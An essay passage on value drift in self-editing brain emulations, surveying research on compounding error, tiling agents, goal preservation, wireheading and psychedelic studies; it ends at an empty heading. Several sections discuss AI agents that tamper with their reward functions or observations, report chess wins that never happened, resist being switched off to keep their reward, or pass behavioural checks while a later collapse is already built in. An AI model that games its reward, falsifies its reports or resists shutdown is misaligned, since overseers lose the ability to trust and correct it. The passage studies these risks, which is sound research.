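The growth comes from discounting. When γ is 0.99, a loss of 100 at step 917 amounts to only about 0.01 when discounted to the first step, so an agent allowed an error of 0.01 can ignore it. A more impatient agent reaches its ceiling much sooner, after about 67 steps when γ is 0.9. An error of 0.01 is a larger share of the maximum loss for this agent, which is 10 rather than 100, but even with an error ten times smaller it would reach the ceiling after about 88 steps.

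Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. At each step, the agent replaces itself with a new version. Every version behaves perfectly until around step 917, and every version after that does the worst thing available. An edit could also make the agent behave as badly as possible only after an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. With γ at 0.99, the expected loss would be just under 0.01, so the agent could accept the edit, but it would lose almost everything if the event happened.

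Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, not forecasts. An agent that made random mistakes would have no particular reason to follow the worst-case path, and they suggest a full study of random errors as future work. But the shape of the curve is worrying even if real drift were much slower. When γ is 0.99, the worst loss doubles about every 69 steps, so it stays under 2 per cent of the ceiling for the first five hundred steps and then rises quickly. An emulation that made one edit a month could go forty years of its own time without visible trouble and lose everything by the seventy-seventh year. At a thousand times human speed, those 76 years would take four weeks.

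It also matters why the emulation discounts the future. If its first version cares very little about what happens at step 917, then by its own values it has lost only 0.01, though the people who have to live with the later versions would have reason to complain. If it discounts because planning far ahead is too difficult, it has lost something it cares about by taking a shortcut. An emulation copied from a person might well discount for the second reason, since people who plan only a few years ahead don't usually think the later years are worthless.

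Two of the model's assumptions clearly don't fit an emulation. First, the agent in the model can turn itself into anything at any moment, while a real emulation would initially have a limited set of settings and little idea what most of them did. Tětek and colleagues expect this to matter less over a long time, because many limited changes may add up to almost any change. Second, the model leaves out correction from outside. An emulation could have an employer, a regulator, friends and saved snapshots, and any of these might interrupt the drift.

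How much checking would help depends on what the checkers looked at. Tětek and colleagues also prove that any version that still chooses within ε of the best, by the first version's values, has lost no more than ε. So if someone could confirm this at every step, the loss would never exceed ε. The checker would need to know what the emulation was going to do, including how it would change itself. Watching its behaviour wouldn't be enough, because the agent in their example behaves perfectly at step 500 even though its later collapse is already built in.

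### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

A successor is hardest to predict when it is more intelligent than the agent that made it, and greater intelligence is often the purpose of the edit. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player would be just as strong. An agent that wants to improve itself therefore has to trust its successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

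In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on logical proof. They called such agents tiling agents if they would approve the construction of successors much like themselves, as a tile repeats across a floor. They found that the most natural design doesn't work because of a theorem proved by the mathematician Martin Löb. People in the field call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

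Suppose a program runs a hospital pharmacy at night and dispenses a drug only after proving that it is safe. Its engineers offer to replace it with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The old program will agree only after proving that the replacement will be safe. It can easily prove that the new version will dispense a drug only if there is a proof that the drug is safe. To conclude that the drug is in fact safe, it also needs to prove that anything provable from these axioms is true. Since the axioms are its own, it has to prove that its own proofs can always be trusted.

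Löb's theorem shows that a program can't accept the principle that whatever its axioms prove is true, unless those axioms are so faulty that they prove everything. Suppose a program does accept the principle, and consider the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then drug X is safe." If the sentence is provable, the program can prove both the sentence and the fact that it is provable, and so can prove that drug X is safe. By the principle, drug X is then safe. The program has now shown that if the sentence is provable, drug X is safe. That is the sentence itself, so the program has proved it and can conclude that drug X is safe without any evidence about the drug. It could prove in the same way that the drug is deadly.

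The old program can therefore check any particular proof that the new one shows it, but it can't establish in advance that proofs it hasn't seen are sound. One solution is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, because a stronger set of axioms can sometimes prove that a weaker set is trustworthy. But then each generation is a little less able than its parent, and after enough generations the axioms can't be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline, though one of them has the strange requirement that the reasoner believe standard set theory is contradictory.

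An emulation wouldn't face the obstacle in this form, since nobody decides whether to adjust a receptor by formal proof. People trust their future judgement every day without proving anything about it. But that trust is sometimes misplaced, and the risk of a serious mistake would add up over a long series of edits. If an emulation made a thousand edits, the number of useful tweaks Hanson assumes, and wanted a 99 per cent chance that none of them did serious harm, the average risk from each edit would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Few people's judgement is that reliable about anything, and hardly anyone could know that theirs was.

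Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch proofs that some agents who reason with probabilities would not want to edit themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would be in. Such an agent would carry out a threat of revenge even if doing so harmed it, provided that being known to do so would have seemed worth the harm beforehand. It therefore has no need to add a desire for revenge to its goals, so Shulman's exception to goal preservation no longer applies.

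In one version of the theory, the agent starts by choosing a plan that covers every situation it might face. An edit could only make it do something the plan could have included, so editing never gains it anything. Demski and colleagues don't find this easy result satisfying, because the agent has no later decisions left to trust.

The other version chooses one action at a time, and it can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red button and a green button, then has its memory of the choice erased, is told that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It knows that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self probably pressed red, it should press red too, and it may get $5 when it could have had $10. Such an agent would have a good reason to edit itself.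 Emulations with many copies would often be in this situation, and some might edit themselves just to agree with each other.

Demski and colleagues need strong assumptions to rule out any reason for editing in this second version. The agent must know how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also assume that each edit can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further edits. The proof therefore doesn't cover a long chain of edits in which each leads to the next, which is how the caseworker's values drifted.

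*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated set of research notes, loosens the first of these assumptions. In the notes, an agent that misjudges its future choice by some amount misjudges the value of an edit by at most that amount, because the proof doesn't magnify the error. This sounds more hopeful than the result of Tětek and colleagues but doesn't conflict with it, since the notes concern a single decision and the exponential loss builds up over many. According to the notes, the error must also shrink as the agent learns, for all the edits it might consider, or it will remain a permanent obstacle.

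Demski and colleagues expect the limits on learning to remain even in better versions of the theory. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any given time it has seen only some of the consequences. Testing the edit on a copy first would only partly help an emulation. If the copy lives with the edit for a year, the original learns what the edit does in a year but must still guess about the next fifty years.

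## Would a mind copied from a human want to keep its goals?

Unlike the agents in those proofs, which start out with a utility function, an emulation would start out with a particular person's muddled wants and that person's attitude to changing them. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable mind to protect its goals, including an enhanced human mind. Others point out that people often let their values change without much protest. A third view, which draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that people hold on to a few commitments and are relaxed about the rest.

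### Why enhancement might bring the drive with it

Bostrom (2012) gives a version of Omohundro's argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that people tend to think staying alive matters more than keeping their goals only because survival is usually one of those goals. A program that can switch bodies or duplicate itself has less reason to care about any particular body, and Bostrom suggests that for such a mind, keeping the same goals might be a large part of survival. An emulation could also switch bodies and duplicate itself, so it might come to see a change of values as a kind of death.

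A mind needs fairly coherent goals before it can protect them, and people's goals often conflict. Those who expect emulations to want to keep their goals think enhancement would fix this, because a more intelligent emulation would notice the conflicts, resolve them, and foresee more clearly what changing its values would lead to.

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that an inconsistent mind would gain much by becoming consistent. In theory, a bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But a person who never bets loses little by being inconsistent, and she saves the effort of sorting out her beliefs. The same seems true of inconsistent wants. Omohundro describes a driver who wastes petrol going in circles between three cities because she always prefers the next one, but most people with muddled preferences never make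 such a trip. An emulation would have a better reason to make its beliefs and wants consistent if its rivals were looking for ways to exploit it.

Bostrom thinks a copy of a person's brain might keep some of its human motives even after becoming superintelligent, but these motives could easily become corrupted during the upload or later enhancement.

### Letting values go

"We humans often seem happy to let our final goals and values drift," Bostrom writes. He explains that we often don't know exactly what our final values are, so we want to be free to change our beliefs about them as we learn more. Apparent drift therefore doesn't necessarily show that we lack a drive to keep our goals. For example, a man who takes up gardening at fifty and finds that he loves it may have discovered a value he already had.

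Other changes do alter a person's final values. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent, which involve this change. In either case the change serves something they already wanted, so it is compatible with the argument for goal preservation. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such desires about its own values.

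The two explanations lead to different predictions about an emulation. If people let their values drift because they can't see them clearly, an emulation that learned to read its own values might start protecting them. If people want some experiences to change them, an emulation would go on accepting such changes however well it understood itself.

### What a person cannot bring himself to do

Frankfurt called his idea volitional necessity, and his best-known illustration is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it because of what he cared about. An addict may be just as unable to refuse a drug, but may wish to be free of the craving. Luther would not have wanted to be rid of his inability, because he cared about continuing to care about his cause.

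That is a kind of goal preservation that doesn't depend on calculating future results. An emulation of Luther would presumably refuse an edit that made recanting easy. But Frankfurt did not think that everything we want constrains us in this way, so the same emulation might accept many other edits.

But the parts of a mind that are free to change may support the parts that are meant to stay fixed. The blogger tsvibt (2025) argues in *Ah Motiva 2* that a human value is spread across the whole mind, rather than held in one piece of brain tissue, one concept or one plan. His example is meeting an old friend after your lives have moved apart. You feel warmth, but it may fade quickly, because you have lost the habits of spending time together and the feeling alone does not usually restore them. The caseworker lost touch with her friends in much this way, although she would have refused an edit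 that removed them directly.

### How well people foresee their own changes

People don't guard against a change they don't expect. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 about how much they had changed or expected to change. In the study of values, 2,717 people recruited through a television show's website, 82 per cent of them women, rated the importance of ten basic values such as success, security and hedonism. Some participants, chosen at random, also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The researchers then compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. Both groups were describing the same decade of life, so their answers should have roughly matched.

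The younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group remembered. The researchers measured this gap with a regression coefficient, where zero would mean no gap. The coefficient was −0.46 for values, −0.14 for personality (in a study of 7,519 people) and −0.19 for preferences such as favourite food (in a study of 7,130). The gap in values narrowed with age, but the coefficient was still −0.34 among people over 50.

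Quoidbach and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time, so the older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this for personality, the researchers used a separate survey that had tested 3,808 American adults twice, about nine years apart. The correlation, which is higher when people change less, was 0.52 between the two tests, 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. People therefore seem to have remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

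Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the separate survey used a different personality test and that the study of values had no such check. The comparison is therefore indirect even for personality, and the actual change in those 2,717 people's values is unknown.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a further objection, which David Berreby reported on Big Think. Suppose that each of your five favourite things has a 40 per cent chance of changing in the next ten years. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so you predict no changes, even though you expect about two in total. People ten years older report two changes on average, so you seem deluded even though you made no mistake. Jarrett makes a similar point about ratings. If you don't know whether you will come to care more or less about security, your best prediction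 is your present score.

Part of the gap in values could arise this way without any illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change. This question avoids the problem, and the gap was still there. People probably underestimate how much they will change in general, but the evidence that they underestimate changes in their values is weaker than the large coefficient suggests.

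The study can't test Frankfurt's idea either, because it combined the changes in all ten values into one score. Someone who didn't change at all on two values and changed a lot on the other eight could get the same score as someone who changed moderately on all ten.

If the illusion is real, people's relaxed attitude to drift is weaker evidence of their wishes than it seems. They may be relaxed because they think they have finished changing. An emulation could find out that it hadn't by running an old snapshot of itself and talking to it. Some might be alarmed and start guarding their values, while others might be a little embarrassed by their earlier selves. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction would be more common.

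### Loyalty to the original

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, asks how loyal an emulation would remain to the person it was copied from. He is looking for a way to build a powerful mind that shares its maker's values, and he thinks making a faster copy of the maker may be the only way.

Wyeth's modest claim, which he calls weak upload sufficiency, is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. If it became the most powerful being in the world, it would protect the original and try to improve her life. He is confident of this and defends it only briefly, mostly from how he expects he would feel. He already cares about his future selves, whether they run on neurons or chips, and he half-seriously avoids squashing bugs as practice for not turning on himself. He allows for exceptions, such as an emulation that runs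 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane.

Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly loyal to the original person, even to the point of serving only what that person wanted before the upload. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of some people and not of others.

A copy could keep the original's values without being loyal to the original. Wyeth wants to solve maths problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else solved them. After an upload, the copy has the same want, but "himself" now means the copy. If there were only enough computer time for one of them, the copy could act on the value it inherited and leave the original with none. Wyeth expects minds like ours to have many values centred on themselves in this way, and he says that moving the centre from the original to the emulation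 could fail.

He also doubts that loyalty would last. Without deliberate steps to prevent it, he expects the emulation's mind to drift away from the original person's, so that it would have to keep studying her to understand what she wanted. He suspects that strong loyalty would usually decay into weak loyalty, or perhaps into something worse.

One commenter thought this would happen quickly. He said that his values had changed in the past ten years, and that a faster copy would have such a different life, with other people's conversation becoming boring, that it would soon diverge. Wyeth answered that we usually endorse the ways our values change, and that he feels protective towards himself of ten or fifteen years ago. The commenter put this endorsement down mostly to the fact that the later self is the one judging. He guessed that only about a tenth of it reflected changes the earlier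 self would have approved, and said he could imagine a version of himself, centuries on, that would horrify him. When he suggested that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted more sweets and toys, Wyeth replied that he had wanted to play with swords and still did. (How much a later self's approval is worth is a question in its own right.)

Another commenter imagined a company that used only faithful emulations competing with one that redesigned its minds freely, for instance by giving them a working memory of a million items. Wyeth hopes regulation would ban reckless modification, or emulations would learn to improve themselves without losing their values. He expects them to need some improvement anyway, because he thinks human brains are inefficient.

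Both sides of this exchange rely on introspection. The weak claim is plausible for a fresh copy, since most people wish their past selves well. But that goodwill is part of the emulation's mind, so an edit could weaken it, as the caseworker's third edit weakened her response to distress. Wyeth allows that a later, self-improved version might no longer care about the original, and calls this an unintended failure by the emulation. His claim therefore offers little reassurance about value drift, which could cause that failure.

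### Editing for consistency

Even if people lack the drive to protect their goals, an emulation could give itself that drive by accident. Bostrom mentions that some people might want to make their final goals less inconsistent. An emulation might see this change as routine, with no sign that it would affect every later decision about its values.

Suppose the caseworker has to choose how to spend a free evening. Offered friends or extra appeals, she chooses friends. Offered extra appeals or rest, she chooses the appeals. But offered rest or friends, she chooses rest, because by then she is tired. Her preferences run in a circle, and she can break it by reversing any one of them:

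| The preference she reverses | Her new order |
|---|---|
| rest over friends | friends, appeals, rest |
| friends over appeals | appeals, rest, friends |
| appeals over rest | rest, friends, appeals |

Each repair changes only one preference, and each puts a different thing first. Her old preferences give her no reason to choose one repair over another, so the choice may depend on her mood or on what her employer suggests. After a bad week at work, she might put rest first. Once she has chosen, though, her preferences have a consistent order, and Omohundro's argument gives her a reason to keep it, even though no drive to protect her values guided the choice.

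*Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a slower way for this to happen. Ngo thinks people often replace several separate values with a simpler one that covers them. Someone who dislikes many particular kinds of damage to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and a child who likes winning games may grow up to want large achievements. The clearest case is utilitarianism, which replaces a mixture of moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. A simpler value gives clear answers where the old ones conflicted, but it also overrides some of them. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, keeping the values one already has. He says most people aren't willing to give up as many intuitions as utilitarians do.

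An emulation that edited itself for consistency could simplify its values faster and further than a person could by thinking. Ngo gives reasons to expect limits, though. He thinks the urge to systematise is strong in morality and weak elsewhere, since hardly anyone wants a theory of their taste in food. He also thinks early AGIs would need to simplify less than humans do, because human brains have less capacity and less data. By the same reasoning, an emulation that gave itself more memory would have less need to simplify its values. Values can also become narrower as well as broader, as when somebody who wanted to do good in general ends up caring mainly about one cause.

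Others doubt that systematising goes as deep as it seems to. People who call themselves strict utilitarians may hold a theory in the verbal part of the mind that conflicts with the other parts. If so, an emulation that made its stated principles perfectly consistent might still behave much as before. Ngo also mentions researchers who model an AI's motivations as "shards", or subagents, rather than as a single set of goals. If a human mind is anything like that, each subagent might resist edits that weakened it while none of them protected the whole. An edit for consistency could then let one group of subagents override the rest.

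Consistency wouldn't give every mind a drive to keep its goals. An emulation could consistently want to go on being surprised by what it comes to love, as Bostrom's parent perhaps did, and it would resist an edit that fixed its other values in place. It could also consistently want its future self to get whatever that self happened to want. Either mind would be consistent and still let most of its values drift. The caseworker would begin to protect her preferences only if they concerned what happens in the world, such as whether the applicants get help, and she could foresee how a change in her would affect that.

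Wyeth isn't sure that even one person's values would always settle into the same final state, and thinks the outcome probably depends on the person's surroundings. If he is right, two copies of the caseworker who have had a month of different experiences could each edit herself to be consistent, end up with different values, and refuse to change them.

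## What happens when a mind can edit its own reward system?

The caseworker's preferences ran in a circle because she was tired by evening. Tiredness, boredom and pleasure are settings that an emulation might change. They affect both what a person does today and what she learns to care about, since people tend to grow attached to whatever has felt good before. An emulation could edit these settings to get more done or just to feel pleasure. Wireheading means producing the feeling or signal of reward directly, instead of getting the things that normally cause it. The name comes from experiments in which rats had wires in their heads.

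### Rats at a pedal

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain and gave it brief pulses of current as it wandered. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a pulse. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, and other laboratories soon began studying it.

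*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews experiments in which rats could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal sent current to certain parts of its brain, a rat might press it thousands of times an hour, and as many as 7,000 at the best site. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the current, and they put up with far more pain for it than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would for food.

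Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus never seemed to get enough stimulation, but rats with electrodes further forward in the brain did. One of the latter pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. So some ways of stimulating reward wear off by themselves, but an emulation trying out settings wouldn't know in advance whether it had found one of these.

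A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a patient known as B-19 a button connected to electrodes in his brain, in an attempt to "cure" his homosexuality. B-19 pressed it over 1,000 times a session and protested when Heath removed the electrodes, according to BBC's *The science of addiction*. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by Lone Frank, describes an American woman whose doctors gave her an electrode for chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it for two years, neglecting her husband, children and hygiene. By the time her family made her seek help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

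### Wanting without liking

The rats may not have been in bliss. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, which plays a large part in this kind of reward, produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge agreed until his own experiments changed his mind late in the decade. Most of his colleagues took much longer to change theirs.

Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of a rat's brain that handle reward. The rats never again chose to eat, drink or pursue anything else, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food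 harder without making them enjoy it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also gave normal ratings to milkshakes.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain has one system for wanting, which depends on dopamine, and another for liking. Repeated drug use can make the wanting system more sensitive for months or years in some people, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less. Edmund Rolls, by contrast, argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that a single specification of what counts as a reward produces both the effort to get it and the feeling on getting it, which would be an efficient way for genes to work.

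If Berridge is right, an emulation that tried to make itself happier could easily fail. Berridge and Kringelbach report in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that wanting comes from a large, widely distributed system and liking from a few small hot spots. Someone turning up settings without much understanding would be more likely to affect the large system. The emulation might then work frantically for something it didn't enjoy, which an employer could mistake for dedication.

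### Agents that deceive themselves

Computer scientists have studied wireheading in agents that have no feelings and only maximise a number. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each move, and its designer wants it to win. But the program that accepts the moves has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. After the change, every position has the maximum value, even a lost one, and the agent's only remaining task is to stop anyone from changing the function back.

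Of the three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues model, the hedonistic one would type the command. As the theorem about goal-keeping agents predicts, the realistic one would leave the command alone, because it would see that its later self would play bad chess. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't stop even the realistic agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. A caseworker could similarly keep her wish to help and arrange to see only good news.

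*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines that kind of tampering by imagining a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent that wants reward sets the box to always show the maximum reward. One that wants to reach a goal makes the box show the goal reached, and one that wants to predict its next observation makes the box show something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it has faked.

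The reward-seeker will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r* be the reward it expects per step if it doesn't use the box. The expected reward from trying the box is at least *P*, since the reward is 1 if the box works. The expected reward from not trying it is at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the agent would get the full reward of 1 if there were no box. Trying the box is therefore better whenever *P* is more than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects a reward of 0.2 without the box will use it by the time it is 56 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure. The threshold rises with *r*, but it stays below certainty as long as *r* is less than 1.

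Ring and Orseau offer arguments for most of this, not full proofs, and their agents have unlimited computing power. They compare the delusion box to drug use, except that the reward-seeker can still think clearly and observe the world. If the world can also damage the agent's code, the reward-seeker's best plan is the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive, because its perfect reward lasts only while it survives. An emulation in permanent bliss might be hard to switch off for the same reason.

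The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent can avoid the trap by using its model of the world to judge outcomes by what it cares about now, such as health and human relations. He concedes that the model has to be accurate, but thinks that an agent without an accurate one would have simpler problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. But an emulation could start with an accurate model and lose it. An edit that made distress less distracting might also make the emulation worse at noticing who was in trouble.

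### A loud route and a quiet one

An emulation could turn its pleasure up until nothing else interested it. If the caseworker did this, she would stop reading appeals. Her employer would notice the same day, and so would her friends if they ran at her speed. She could also see the danger beforehand, because the label on the edit would describe it fairly well.

Editing a reward system can also change values indirectly, through learning. Boredom, effort and guilt make some activities less attractive than others, and people become attached to what they keep doing. If the caseworker turns down one of these feelings, she will spend her time differently, and over the following months what she cares about will change too.

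Suppose that every evening she chooses between seeing friends and reading extra appeals. She is equally fond of both, at 10 points each, but loses 2 points for the effort of going out and 4 for the boredom of the appeals. She sees her friends, because that scores 8 and the appeals score 6. She then edits the boredom penalty down to 1 point, so the appeals score 9 and she reads them instead. Suppose also that her fondness for whichever she neglects fades by 1 per cent an evening. If she restored the boredom penalty within 22 evenings, she would go back to seeing her friends. After 23 evenings, seeing friends would score about 5.9 and the appeals 6, so she would keep reading appeals even with the original penalty restored. At a thousand times human speed, those 23 days take 33 minutes of outside time.

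The numbers are invented, but the same thing would happen wherever neglected attachments faded far enough. An inspector who compared her settings with the originals would find no difference, because the change is now in what she has learned. Restoring a snapshot would undo the change, but it would also erase the effects of everything else that had happened to her since.

This makes the indirect route hard to notice, even for someone looking for it. The edit works as described, and a copy that tried it for an afternoon would report only that the work was less dull. By the time her attachments have shifted, the shift looks like the result of ordinary experience, which nobody thinks needs approval. Her employer also has no reason to complain about an emulation that works more.

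She might not notice her wants changing either. In a study described by Robinson and Berridge, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons gave placebo and that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An emulation asked what it wants could therefore fail to mention a new want while it was still small.

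### Would it really wirehead?

Most people who know about heroin don't take it, even though they believe it would feel wonderful. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner 2022) offers an explanation. When a system learns by trial and error, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to want rubbish in bins without ever wanting the reward itself. Such a system would have a reason not to press a button that gave it reward for nothing, because pressing it would train the system to want to press buttons instead of binning rubbish.

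Critics replied that some systems also learn to predict reward and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward, and that these might well press the reward button. A clever enough learner might also notice that all its successes brought reward, and start to aim for reward itself. Humans seem to be a mixture, since most of us want many things besides pleasure but sometimes want pleasure for its own sake.

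Turner's argument is reassuring about minds that might edit themselves to get more reward, but worrying about edits made for other reasons. If reward shapes what a mind wants without being what it wants, then an edit to boredom or guilt would still change the future wants of a mind that never cared about pleasure. The rubbish-collecting system refuses the button because it can foresee what the button would train it to do, but the caseworker can't foresee how a new boredom setting would train her.

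People also have reasons to refuse heroin that are unrelated to their other values, such as overdose, arrest, withdrawal and a tolerance that makes each dose weaker. An emulation might edit out most of these. It could also try the experience for an hour, with a program set in advance to restore yesterday's snapshot. Removing withdrawal wouldn't make this safe, though, because Robinson and Berridge argue that withdrawal isn't the main cause of addiction, and people relapse months or years after it has ended. Among people who try heroin, 25 to 40 per cent become addicted. They aren't a random sample, but an emulation with many copies would have many chances to become addicted.

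Better evidence would come from people who can adjust their own mood with a device, but there are very few. Frank describes a 33-year-old German man with an electrode in his reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. His neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness out of ten. He rated it 2 at 1 volt and 10 at 4 volts, where he had no anxiety at all. At 5 volts he felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety came back. They settled on 3 volts. The next day the man asked to be a "little happier" for the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused.

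The man didn't ask for ecstasy, though he had felt it the day before. He asked for a modest change from a state he already considered fine, but he could have made the same request again a month later. Specialists disagree about where such requests lead. The neurologist Helen Mayberg told Frank that stimulating the reward system produces people who "demand more and more current", while the psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer said that too much current at the site he uses only made patients feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. An emulation could change its own setting without having to ask a doctor like Synofzik.

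### The case for turning it up

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with the man's request. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise everyone's normal level of well-being. He proposes "gradients of bliss" rather than the life of Olds's rats. People would still feel better or worse as things go well or badly, but their feelings would range from good to superb instead of from misery to contentment. Their preferences could stay in the same order, so in his view they would become happier versions of themselves without being corrupted.

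If the caseworker added 5 points to every activity, an evening with her friends would still score higher, 13 to 11, and her attachments would develop as before. If she instead removed everything unpleasant, including the effort and the boredom, the two evenings would tie at 10. Only raising all feelings equally is sure to keep her preferences in order. Nobody knows how to do that in a brain, where the same settings affect many feelings by different amounts.

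A strict hedonist can go further and say that it wouldn't matter if her preferences did change, because pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself. The best-known reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a tank in which electrodes would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you believed they were real. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do and are. Unlike heroin, the machine has no side effects, so the example isolates the question of whether pleasure is all that matters.

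Most people do refuse when researchers ask them. But Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and asked whether they would like to leave. Most chose to stay if their real life was in a prison, and about half chose to stay even if they were really rich artists in Monaco. De Brigard suggests that people prefer whatever life they already have. That preference would protect an emulation from a large first edit, but it might not stop a series of small ones, because after each edit the life it already had would be the edited one.

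Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study*, also found that most people refused the machine. Many more were willing to take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant, and a large majority would take one that improved their functioning. The offers were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the intuition Nozick relied on is strongest against the direct route and weak against the kind of edit the caseworker makes.

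Hedonists have their own reason to object to some of the caseworker's edits. Pearce cares about everybody's suffering, as would any hedonist who counts other people's pleasure as much as their own. If the caseworker made herself blissful and stopped reading applications, the applicants would go without help, and the overall balance of pleasure and suffering might well be worse.

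## What do psychedelics and psychiatric drugs show about choosing to change one's own mind?

Very few people have a device like that of the German patient who asked to be a "little happier", but many millions take drugs that act on the brain, often because they want to feel or behave differently. Researchers have tested some of these people before and after they took a drug. Taking such a drug is the closest thing to a self-edit that anyone can study today. A person decides to take it, the drug changes how her brain works, and her wants may have changed by the time she decides whether to take more.

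### One strong dose

Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, is a psychedelic like LSD. Psychologists usually describe personality by five traits, which don't change much after the age of about 30. One of them is openness, meaning imagination and an interest in art and new ideas. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin*, reported that a high dose raised openness in healthy adults. In those who had a mystical experience during the session, openness was still higher more than a year later.

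*Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that MacLean's team studied 52 people, none of whom had taken a psychedelic before. According to *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality*, the team pooled two trials, and the original trial showed no significant change in openness by itself. Later results have been mixed. A trial without a placebo group found higher openness six months after psilocybin, but a placebo-controlled trial by the same researchers found no significant rise after one month.

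In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 89 healthy volunteers to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin or a starch placebo. The psilocybin groups did not differ significantly from the placebo group on any of the five personality traits one week or twelve weeks later.

A trial of this size can rule out only a large effect. With 30 people in each group, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people in each group.

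### Hope and self-selection

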